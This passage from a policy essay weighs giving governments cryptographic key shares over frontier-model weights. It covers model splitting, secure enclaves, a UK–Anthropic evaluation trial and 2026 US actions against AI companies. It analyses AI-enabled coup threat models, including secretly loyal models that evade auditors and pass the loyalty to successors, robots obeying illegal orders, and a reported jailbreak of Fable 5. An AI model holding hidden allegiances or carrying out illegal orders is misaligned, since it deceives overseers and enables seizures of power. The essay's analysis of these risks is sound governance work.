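For that second problem the note adds *kill switches*, which the leaders of every founding member could use to shut down the data centres. The note doesn't say whether one founder could act alone. If so, a single government could stop the project, though opening its weights would take six. That bias is sensible if the main danger is a seizure of power, but it would let any founder threaten to shut off a system the others depended on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, warned that a malicious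 actor with access to such a mechanism could easily abuse it.

Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. Under a milder alternative, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States defected, the other founders could withdraw their computing power but could not disable the American chips.

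The note lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips as reasons for the United States to agree. It also suggests that the other countries could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make chips, or to supply China instead. According to the note, these threats are very unlikely today and would probably become credible only if governments believed that AGI was close.

The note expresses doubt about the whole plan. It is work in progress from a line of research that the author does not intend to continue, and it describes its own specifics as almost certainly wrong. It raises concerns about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power in a single project, and acknowledges that nine rich countries would be making decisions for most of the world's people. A footnote adds that the author has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because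 ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

### Earlier ways of sharing control of a model

Well before Forethought's note, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) suggested a technical approach that divides the model instead of a key. Each party would hold some of the weights, so nobody could run the whole model without the others.

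A piece of a model, unlike a piece of a key, is useful by itself because its holder can try to train a replacement for the rest. Martic and colleagues at DeepMind therefore measured how much more training an attacker would need to recover the original model's performance. They assumed the attacker had part of the trained model and all of its training data, or the simulated environment in which it had learned. They tested image recognition models and models that had learned to act in Atari games and 3D environments.

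The game-playing models were harder to rebuild because the attacker had no record of how the trained models had played. The type of the missing weights and their location in the model mattered more than their number. The paper concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive.

Splitting the weights would protect poorly against the company that built the model. A frontier developer has the training data, chips and engineers, so it is best able to replace a missing piece. If a regulator held a tenth of the weights, the company might be able to retrain that tenth for much less than the original model cost. Under Shamir's scheme, by contrast, a company one share short of the required number learns nothing about the secret.

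Two older techniques avoid this weakness. In *secure multi-party computation*, each party holds a random-looking share of every weight, and their computers jointly compute an answer without any of them seeing the model. In *homomorphic encryption*, a computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers, and the parties can set up the encryption so that reading the result requires all of their keys.

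Both approaches would give a government more control than a share of a stored key does. The company would need the government's computers, or its key, for every answer the model gave, so the government could stop a running model at once by refusing. The obstacle is speed. Reuel and colleagues report that even the best encrypted methods for this kind of model ran about 100 times slower than ordinary computing. An answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes, and a company would need roughly 100 times as many chips to serve the same customers.

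Encrypted computing has since become practical for small problems. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, for example, medical sites fitted a survival model for lymphoma patients using a key they held jointly.

A *secure enclave*, the kind of protected hardware used for attested key release, is much faster because the chip works on unencrypted data behind a barrier. Using enclaves to share control of a model was still hypothetical when Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, but a trial later that year took a first step toward it.

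### A trial with the UK government and Anthropic

Safety testing often creates a standoff. A company doesn't want to hand its model to a government, and the government doesn't want to show the company its test questions, which may cover subjects such as biological weapons. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial in which the two sides ran a test without either having to give up its material. The non-profit OpenMined ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

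Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied a set of biology questions. Each put its material on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up versions, and both organisations then read and signed it. A machine in Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 chip proved that it was running the approved software, received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, and ran the test. It sent the results to the researcher, then shut down and erased what remained.

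Either side could have stopped the test by refusing to sign. Beers and Toner conclude that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control of an evaluation.

The test was small. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's private models, and its questions were five rows from a public dataset. Agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the protected chip at less than 5% and concluded that the human process of reaching agreement most needed shortening.

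The trial used one protected chip, but a frontier model needs many working together. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. They also did not try to hide the model's architecture, which the researcher could see in full.

A more basic limit was that the institute could block only this one computation, which used its own questions, and had no say over anything else Anthropic did with the model. A required share would have to cover the company's private use of its own weights, which the trial did not attempt.

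OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test of the same approach. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the evaluation group AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers never saw the weights, and the questions and answers were hidden from Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that a company will load a commercially valuable model into a machine whose software an outside body has also approved. However, Google kept its own copy of the weights and could use it as it liked.

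The companies in both projects took part voluntarily. Beers and Toner note that the model's owner could refuse any request in OpenMined's projects up to then. They suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research.

### One government or several

Giving a single national regulator a required key share would be simpler than Forethought's project. It would need no treaty, and the company could keep its model and its business. The company would also keep some control over the key, whereas the founders of Forethought's project would hold all the shares.

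| | Nine founding states, any six of which can open | One national regulator with a required share |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to open the weights? | Six governments | The regulator and the company's custodians |
| Who can block opening? | Any four governments | The regulator or the company |
| What would company leaders need in order to misuse a locked model? | Six governments | The regulator |
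| What would one government need in order to misuse it? | Five other governments | The company |

The two arrangements protect about equally well against company leaders, as long as the national regulator is honest and alert. They differ most when the danger comes from the government. Under Forethought's plan, a president who wanted to use the model to stay in power would need the consent of five foreign governments, whose officials the president cannot appoint or dismiss.

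That safeguard disappears when all the public shares belong to one government. Splitting the shares among nine of its departments does not restore the safeguard if the president can give orders to six of them.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the custodians' independence. Suppose the United States wants to misuse the model and each of the other eight founders has a one-in-five chance of giving in, whatever the others do. The United States would get the five it needs only about 1% of the time. If a single official controlled all eight decisions, the chance would be 20%, and if that official already took orders from the president, it would be close to 100%. The 1% figure is too optimistic because the founders are mostly American allies, several of them rely on the United States for their defence, and a president could pressure all of them in the same week.

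If only one government were involved, the company would be the only outside check on it, and that government has many ways to pressure the company. A foreign government can refuse with much less to fear.

Control by several governments has a further advantage if each is subject to the others' decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes a hypothetical trade between two institutes that worry about each other's technology, in which each gives the other some direct control over how its technology is used. Each then has a reason to use its veto carefully. A national regulator has no such reason for restraint, because the company it regulates has no comparable power over it.

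Other countries would also have reason to object to a key held by one government. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware controls under a single country's jurisdiction could create new dependence on that country, and that officials could use them to deny access for political reasons. If a US regulator refused to renew a model's permission, hospitals and businesses abroad that used it would likewise be cut off, and they would have no vote in the decision.

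Involving more governments creates other problems. Forethought lists slower decisions and weaker security among the disadvantages of an international project compared with an American one. Spies would need to steal six shares to open the weights, but they could target nine governments. If four founders lost their shares, or withheld them in a dispute, nobody could open the encrypted weights.

In principle, a compromise could give the company, its national regulator and one allied government a required share each. In the small example from the previous section, the master key was 11. The regulator could keep its 6, the allied government could hold 9, and the company's part could become 13. These add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The president would then need the allied government's consent, and no government would have to join a nine-nation project. But the allied government could also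 shut an American company out of its own model for its own reasons. No known proposal takes this form, and it is hard to imagine the United States accepting it except in an emergency.

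## Which seizures of power a government share would block

A required share stops someone only if they need to decrypt the weights, they can't do so without the official who holds the share, and that official refuses. Many of the ways AI could help someone take power don't meet all three conditions. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought in April 2025, is still the fullest account of these methods. It covers both officials and executives, so it is useful for judging whether a government share would stop either group.

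### Three ways AI could help someone take power

Forethought identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

*Singular loyalty* means that the AI systems working for a company, a ministry or an army openly obey one leader. Unlike human staff, they might never refuse or expose an illegal order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The military is in a hurry, and the robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. The head of state can demand this loyalty openly because a commander-in-chief has a plausible claim to obedience.

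A *secret loyalty* is a hidden allegiance built into an AI model. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would make its successor loyal in the same way, and a later model might help design or run military systems. Outside auditors could miss the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than theirs. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that a company would have found this very hard to get away with at the time, partly because training leaves records and employees might run their own tests.

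*Exclusive access* means only a few people can use the most capable AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects. It also expects fewer people inside each project to use the best model as AI takes over the research. Davidson told AXRP that companies have exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in a model's development to get it.

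A key share mainly affects exclusive access, because it gives the government a say in who can run a stored model. Forethought would also let trusted outsiders, including auditors and legislators from several parties, use powerful AI so that no small group has a large advantage. An official who refuses a key can block access, but that doesn't give those outsiders any.

### Four actors and four designs

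The table below shows who could open a stored model under four designs. It assumes that every copy of the weights is encrypted, that the model is not running, and that the company's leaders can direct all of the company's custodians. "Officials" are the people who control the government's share. In the voting design, the government and four other custodians hold one share each, and any three of the five can open the weights.

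| Who tries to open the model | Company holds every share | Government share required | Government can open alone | Government has one vote in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership alone | Succeeds, because it directs every custodian | Blocked unless an official consents | Succeeds with the company's own key | Succeeds if it controls three of the other four custodians |
| Officials alone | Blocked unless the company gives in | Blocked unless the company gives in | Succeed if they have the encrypted file and enough chips | Blocked unless they control two more custodians |
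| Leadership and officials together | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed unless at least three custodians are independent of both |
| Outside thief who has the encrypted file | Must steal the company's key | Must steal from both the company and the government | Can steal from either one | Must steal three shares |

The required share is the only design that prevents both company leaders and officials from acting alone, whoever the other custodians are. It is also the closest cryptographic match to a Forethought recommendation that contracts between AI companies and governments let each side veto especially dangerous projects, though Forethought does not suggest using keys for this.

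The worst design is one that lets the government open the weights alone. It does not block a seizure of power by the company's leaders or by government officials, and it gives a thief a second place to steal access from.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company and the government each have a 10% chance of having their key material stolen, independently of each other. A thief would get a working key 10% of the time if the company holds everything, 1% of the time if a government share is required, and 19% of the time if either party's key is enough. In the voting design, the figure is about 0.9% if each of the five custodians has a 10% chance of having a share stolen. However, a company could get much of this benefit by splitting the key among its own staff in different places, so theft is a weak reason for involving a government. None of the designs protects against a thief who copies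 decrypted weights from a running machine.

Only the voting design can stop company leaders and officials who work together, and only if three of the five custodians answer to neither group. A required share held by an independent third party would also stop them.

A required government share adds no cryptographic protection against officials acting alone, because they need the company's cooperation whether the company holds every share or the government holds one. Holding a share does change how much officials can offer or threaten to get that cooperation.

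### What a required share leaves untouched

An executive could plan a takeover without asking for a key if an official had already approved the machines for ordinary research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. Some insiders would have privileged access, possibly to versions with fewer safeguards. Stix and colleagues warn that this could let a company accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

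Expiring permissions would let the official stop such a model, but only after the official learned of the misuse from a source outside the key system. Stix and colleagues recommend setting rules on who may use internal models and having two internal bodies supervise their use. Forethought recommends logging internal use and showing the logs to trusted outsiders.

An official with a key share and no such information has little real control. Rosenbacke (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that people are in control only if they can notice that something is badly wrong, object to it, halt the system and undo the result, and stand to lose something if they fail to. The official could object to a request and stop a model from loading, but could not notice misuse from the requests alone. Refusing the next request would not undo a hacking campaign or a successor model's training, and the official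 might have little to lose by approving everything.

A government key share would not remove a secret loyalty that someone had built into a model during training. The encryption would protect the compromised model, and each later approval by the official would help to spread it. A regulator could refuse to approve any model until independent auditors had examined it, though the auditors might miss the loyalty. Davidson suggested another safeguard that needs no key, in which two separate developers train their own models and each developer's AI can audit the other's.

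A locked archive could even help to conceal a model's secret loyalty. Davidson pointed out that someone might invent a better test years later and use it on stored weights to expose what the company had done. The company would want to prevent such tests, and a complicit official could help by refusing to give auditors a key.

Forethought also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of a model just after training and keeping copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights. A regulator with a copy could check that the company was loading the model the auditors had examined. The regulator could not use it to stop or run the model, or to detect a loyalty the model already had when the fingerprint was taken.

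Among Forethought's fictional scenarios, a required share would help most in the one where a company automates its own staff and then a large part of industry. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders its robots to build an army of tiny drones. A company growing that fast would need key releases for new data centres, so an official could have slowed it down. But the official would have had to recognise the danger while the growth still looked like commercial success.

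The share would do much less in another scenario, in which the US government combines frontier AI development into one project under a single director. The director gives all new systems a secret loyalty, and they pass their security tests. A custodian at the Pentagon would then have no reason to withhold the share. In a third scenario, a president and a few senior officials have sole access to the best hacking AI and use it against the military's own robots. The government's share would not stop them if one of those officials held it.

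Leaders with enough chips and expertise could also train a similar model outside the scheme and never need the official's share.

### How a power to refuse becomes a power to direct

An official who can only refuse may still get a company to do things, most simply by attaching conditions to consent. The official might agree to a new data centre if the company serves a particular agency first, removes a safeguard for the police or drops a customer the president dislikes. The company unlocks the weights itself, so the official never needs the company's key shares.

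The conditions can start out sensible. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines an administration that approves models only if they have guardrails against helping users build cyberweapons. A later administration could use the same power to ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel also gives the real example of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

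An official can pressure a company by threatening delay, without ever refusing a request. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day. A month's wait would cost the company $600 million, so a concession that costs less would be worth making. The official can say the request is still under review, so the company has no formal refusal to challenge in court. If permissions expire every day or every hour, the official can also threaten the company's existing business.

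American courts have recognised the same danger in building permits. A landowner may give up land or money that the authorities could not otherwise take without compensation, because the permit is worth far more.

Officials could also put pressure on the company's custodians. Officials who held a required share would know whose cooperation they still needed, perhaps that of only two or three people. A government can investigate a person, withdraw a security clearance or threaten an employer's contracts. Davidson expected that AI companies might be in a weak bargaining position if the executive branch demanded models without guardrails. The government's control over the next key release would weaken that position further.

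Events in 2026 suggest that officials can gain this kind of influence without a key share. Constantin reported that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted cybersecurity models. The government's review of models had expanded to cover who could use them. This makes it more plausible that officials would use a key share in the same way, but it also means the share would add less to their power than if they had no such influence already.

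A law could limit the abuse by listing the permitted reasons for refusal and setting a deadline for each decision. If an official misses the deadline, an ordinary permit law can treat the silence as approval. But where the government's key share is required, silence has the effect of a refusal unless someone else, such as a court, holds a copy of that share.

Loesel would avoid the problem by relying only on voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that examines models before release. Testing without a veto gives officials much less to bargain with. It also does little to stop a chief executive who plans to misuse a model, who can decline to submit it.

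The advantage of a required share over escrow is that it can reduce what company leaders can do alone without letting officials use the model, as long as the company is willing to refuse the government. This follows the reasoning of *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which argues that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but also that more control for one party does not always mean less for another.

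### A simple model with invented numbers

Rose Hadshar told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, recorded in December 2025, that government oversight of AI companies might reduce the risk of a coup by a company but make officials more likely to abuse their position. Hadshar called this trade-off "shifting probability mass around".

A short formula shows when the shift is worth making:

Risk = l·g + s·y

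- l is the chance that company leaders attempt to misuse the model to take power.
- g is the chance that the official consents when they do.
- s is the chance that officials attempt to misuse it.
- y is the chance that the company yields when they do.

Without a government share, the leaders need nobody's consent, so g is 100%. With a required share, g falls, but y rises because officials have more leverage over the company. To use invented numbers, suppose l is 2%, and the share cuts g to 20% and raises y from 10% to 30%.

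| Chance that officials attempt misuse (s) | Risk without the share | Risk with a required share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% × 100% + 2% × 10% = 2.2% | 2% × 20% + 2% × 30% = 1.0% |
| 10% | 2% × 100% + 10% × 10% = 3.0% | 2% × 20% + 10% × 30% = 3.4% |

The share cuts the total risk by more than half if officials are as likely as company leaders to attempt misuse, but slightly increases it if officials are five times as likely.

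The share removes l × (1 − g) from the danger posed by company leaders, which is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%. It adds s times the increase in y to the danger posed by officials, which is s × 20%. The two are equal when s is 8%, so with these numbers the share helps as long as officials are less than four times as likely as company leaders to attempt a seizure.

That limit moves a long way when the assumptions change.

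| Assumption changed | The share lowers total risk if s is below |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Half of the leaders' attempts use machines already approved | 4% |
| The official consents to 80% of the leaders' attempts | 2% |
| y rises only to 15%, because the custodian resists political pressure | 32% |

The last two rows concern the custodian's character and position. An official who approves almost everything provides little protection against executives but still gives the government leverage. A custodian who would refuse both the president and the company makes the share worthwhile even if officials are a much greater danger than executives.

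The formula treats a misused model as equally bad in anyone's hands, but officials also have soldiers and police, so they may be more likely to succeed. If misuse by officials were twice as likely to end in an actual seizure of power, the limit in the first row would fall from 8% to 4%. Adding the two risks also slightly overstates the total, because both attempts could happen at once. Finally, the formula omits attempts that leaders and officials plan together. A required share would not stop such an attempt if one of the plotters held it.

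Nobody has good estimates of l and s. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He wondered whether it should be higher, since both companies and officials could attempt a coup.

The arguments conflict on whether company leaders or a president would be more dangerous. Company leaders already have access to the models, and Davidson saw few effective checks on them. But they would probably need secret loyalties to get control of an army, and these are technically difficult and could be discovered. A president can act openly and claim legal authority at each step. Most of Davidson's historical examples also involve soldiers and heads of state, including Venezuela's slide from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule. This is reason enough to take a high value of s seriously, but it does not show that s is four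 times l.

### The case for a government custodian

One argument for giving a public body a share is that little constrains a company without one. In April 2026, Anthropic decided by itself not to release its Mythos model widely because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observes that no regulator could have required that decision, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The public therefore depended on the judgement of a few executives it had not chosen.

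Officials have to answer to more people. Voters can remove a government, courts can overturn its decisions, and the law requires officials to act for public purposes. Some agencies also have decades of experience protecting secret keys from foreign spies. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

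The main reply is that these checks are slow, and someone trying to seize power will try to escape them. Elections come every few years, while an official may have to decide on a key request in a day. A court can review a decision only if someone knows about it and brings a case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with theirs, and warns that those in power could use AI to pursue their own goals. And most of the security experts work for agencies that take orders from the president.

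This reply is strongest against a custodian inside the president's chain of command and weaker against a court or a regulator whose head the president cannot easily dismiss. Such a body would still be slow, but when it is deciding whether to open a new model at all, even a slow refusal is often enough.

### The case against

One argument against a government share is that the state can send the police if a company's leaders misuse a model, while the company can only go to court, complain in public or refuse to cooperate if the state misuses it. A government share makes refusing harder. Hadshar raised the possibility that a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power. A company's own key shares openly provide some of the same protection, so anything that makes the company more likely to give them up weakens a check on the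 government.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the White House's unpublished testing framework covered and who had access to it. A custodian working under similar secrecy could attach a condition to every approval without the public knowing.

Partisan use of the government's share may be the most likely abuse, because it doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. An official could approve requests faster for companies that support the president. A president who believes that political opponents might use a company's models to take power also has a motive to give the share to a loyalist.

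Supporters of a government share can answer that the government has the power to coerce AI companies whether or not it holds a key. In 2026 the executive branch used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, which led the company to disable them for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Denying officials a key share would not have prevented that, and it would leave company leaders without an outside check on which model weights they unlock.

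The answer is persuasive about shutting models down, since officials can already do that by other means, but less persuasive about bargaining. A formal order names a legal basis, and the company that receives it can tell the public and challenge it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government did not publish its order to Anthropic, but Anthropic announced it the same day. If an official instead leaves a key request unanswered for three weeks, the company has much less to announce, and the official can blame a technical fault.

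To help with this, the government's machine could log every request, reply and delay, and send copies to the courts and to members of Congress from both parties. Forethought similarly recommends sharing information about AI projects with several legislators from each major party. A log would show if one company waited longer than its rivals. It would not include a condition that an official mentioned over the phone, and it would be of little use if nobody who read it could overrule the custodian.

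## How the US executive used its power over frontier models in 2026

The closest evidence of how officials might use a key share is how they have used their existing powers. In 2026 the US executive branch put heavy pressure on AI companies four times. The Defense Department demanded new contract terms from Anthropic and blacklisted the company when it refused. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, asked several companies to pause research on cryptography. These are only four cases from one administration, but the documents and court rulings are unusually detailed.

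### The Defense Department's demand

Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

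On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

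Hegseth made two designations under separate procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which reached very different conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, along with a wider government ban on Anthropic's technology. In late August, she ruled for the company in a 59-page decision. She found that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026), and saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The ruling did not oblige the department to keep using Claude (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*), and officials were already replacing it.

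The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the second designation, although the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. On 25 September the same two upheld the designation over the third judge's dissent, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk under the law.

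Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation the panel upheld remained in force.

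The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different laws and different decisions. Lin's finding about motive is more worrying for a government key share because, if it survives appeal, it means senior officials used a security power to punish a company for criticising them.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work.

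Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), reposting a Bloomberg story, reported that the letter's main demand was that Anthropic not give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from the department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The order took effect at once and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A customer's account doesn't show the nationality of the person typing, and one business account may serve staff from a dozen countries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

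Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The letter gave no details of that danger, but Anthropic learned more from conversations with officials. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

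The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and described the flaws Fable had found as minor and already known.

The Anthropic order received little review inside the government. Lutnick had used an *"is informed" letter*, a confidential notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not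 have to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

Within a week, on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. On 23 June a legal software company that used Anthropic's models asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Part of the legal dispute was whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model.

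On 26 June, before any known court ruling, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US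 interests.

The record does not show which change mattered more to Lutnick, but officials who could keep a model offline received commitments that went well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House turned its attention to OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary testing framework, but GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was.

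In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials cited security concerns and wanted more time for testing. OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month.

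OpenAI complied on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*), but chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version fell below the company's critical threshold for hacking. When tested on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one (Fortune, 2026).

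The limits lasted about two weeks. When they ended, a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies don't need permission to release models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Critics call this arrangement de facto licensing. They argue that a company has little real choice about joining a voluntary system when the government can block its product by other means. Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera in July is good evidence for this. Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path.

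The administration argues in its defence that participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise says the order stops short of formal licensing. The limits on GPT-5.6 were also temporary, and OpenAI linked them to the framework not yet being in place.

Both descriptions can be accurate. No known law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the White House made its request less than two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's best models off the market. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI took this into account.

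The order offers a company little protection if a voluntary request becomes a demand. Its promise not to authorise mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section leaves every agency's existing powers intact. Under the Federal Register text, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue based on the promise alone.

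The framework has done little to make decisions more predictable for outsiders, who still could not read it in mid-October. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is right, the agency has been using something close to a veto, which the order does not give it.

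### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA also tried to influence what companies did with their models. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. They had not broken any widely used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from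 helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Reuters reported the next day that they and Google had all paused such work at the NSA's request. According to the same Reuters report, the NSA was considering requiring researchers to hold security clearances and to give it a first look at important findings (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

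### Criteria and courts

In none of the four episodes did officials publish a test that a company could have checked itself against beforehand.

| Episode | Form of the demand | Published criteria | First court ruling | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude contract terms | Ultimatum, then formal designations | Only the general wording of the laws | 22 days after notice | Nine months so far |
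| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Confidential order | None | None known before it ended | 18 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | None | None known | About two weeks |
| Cryptography research | Request | None | None known | Since October or November |

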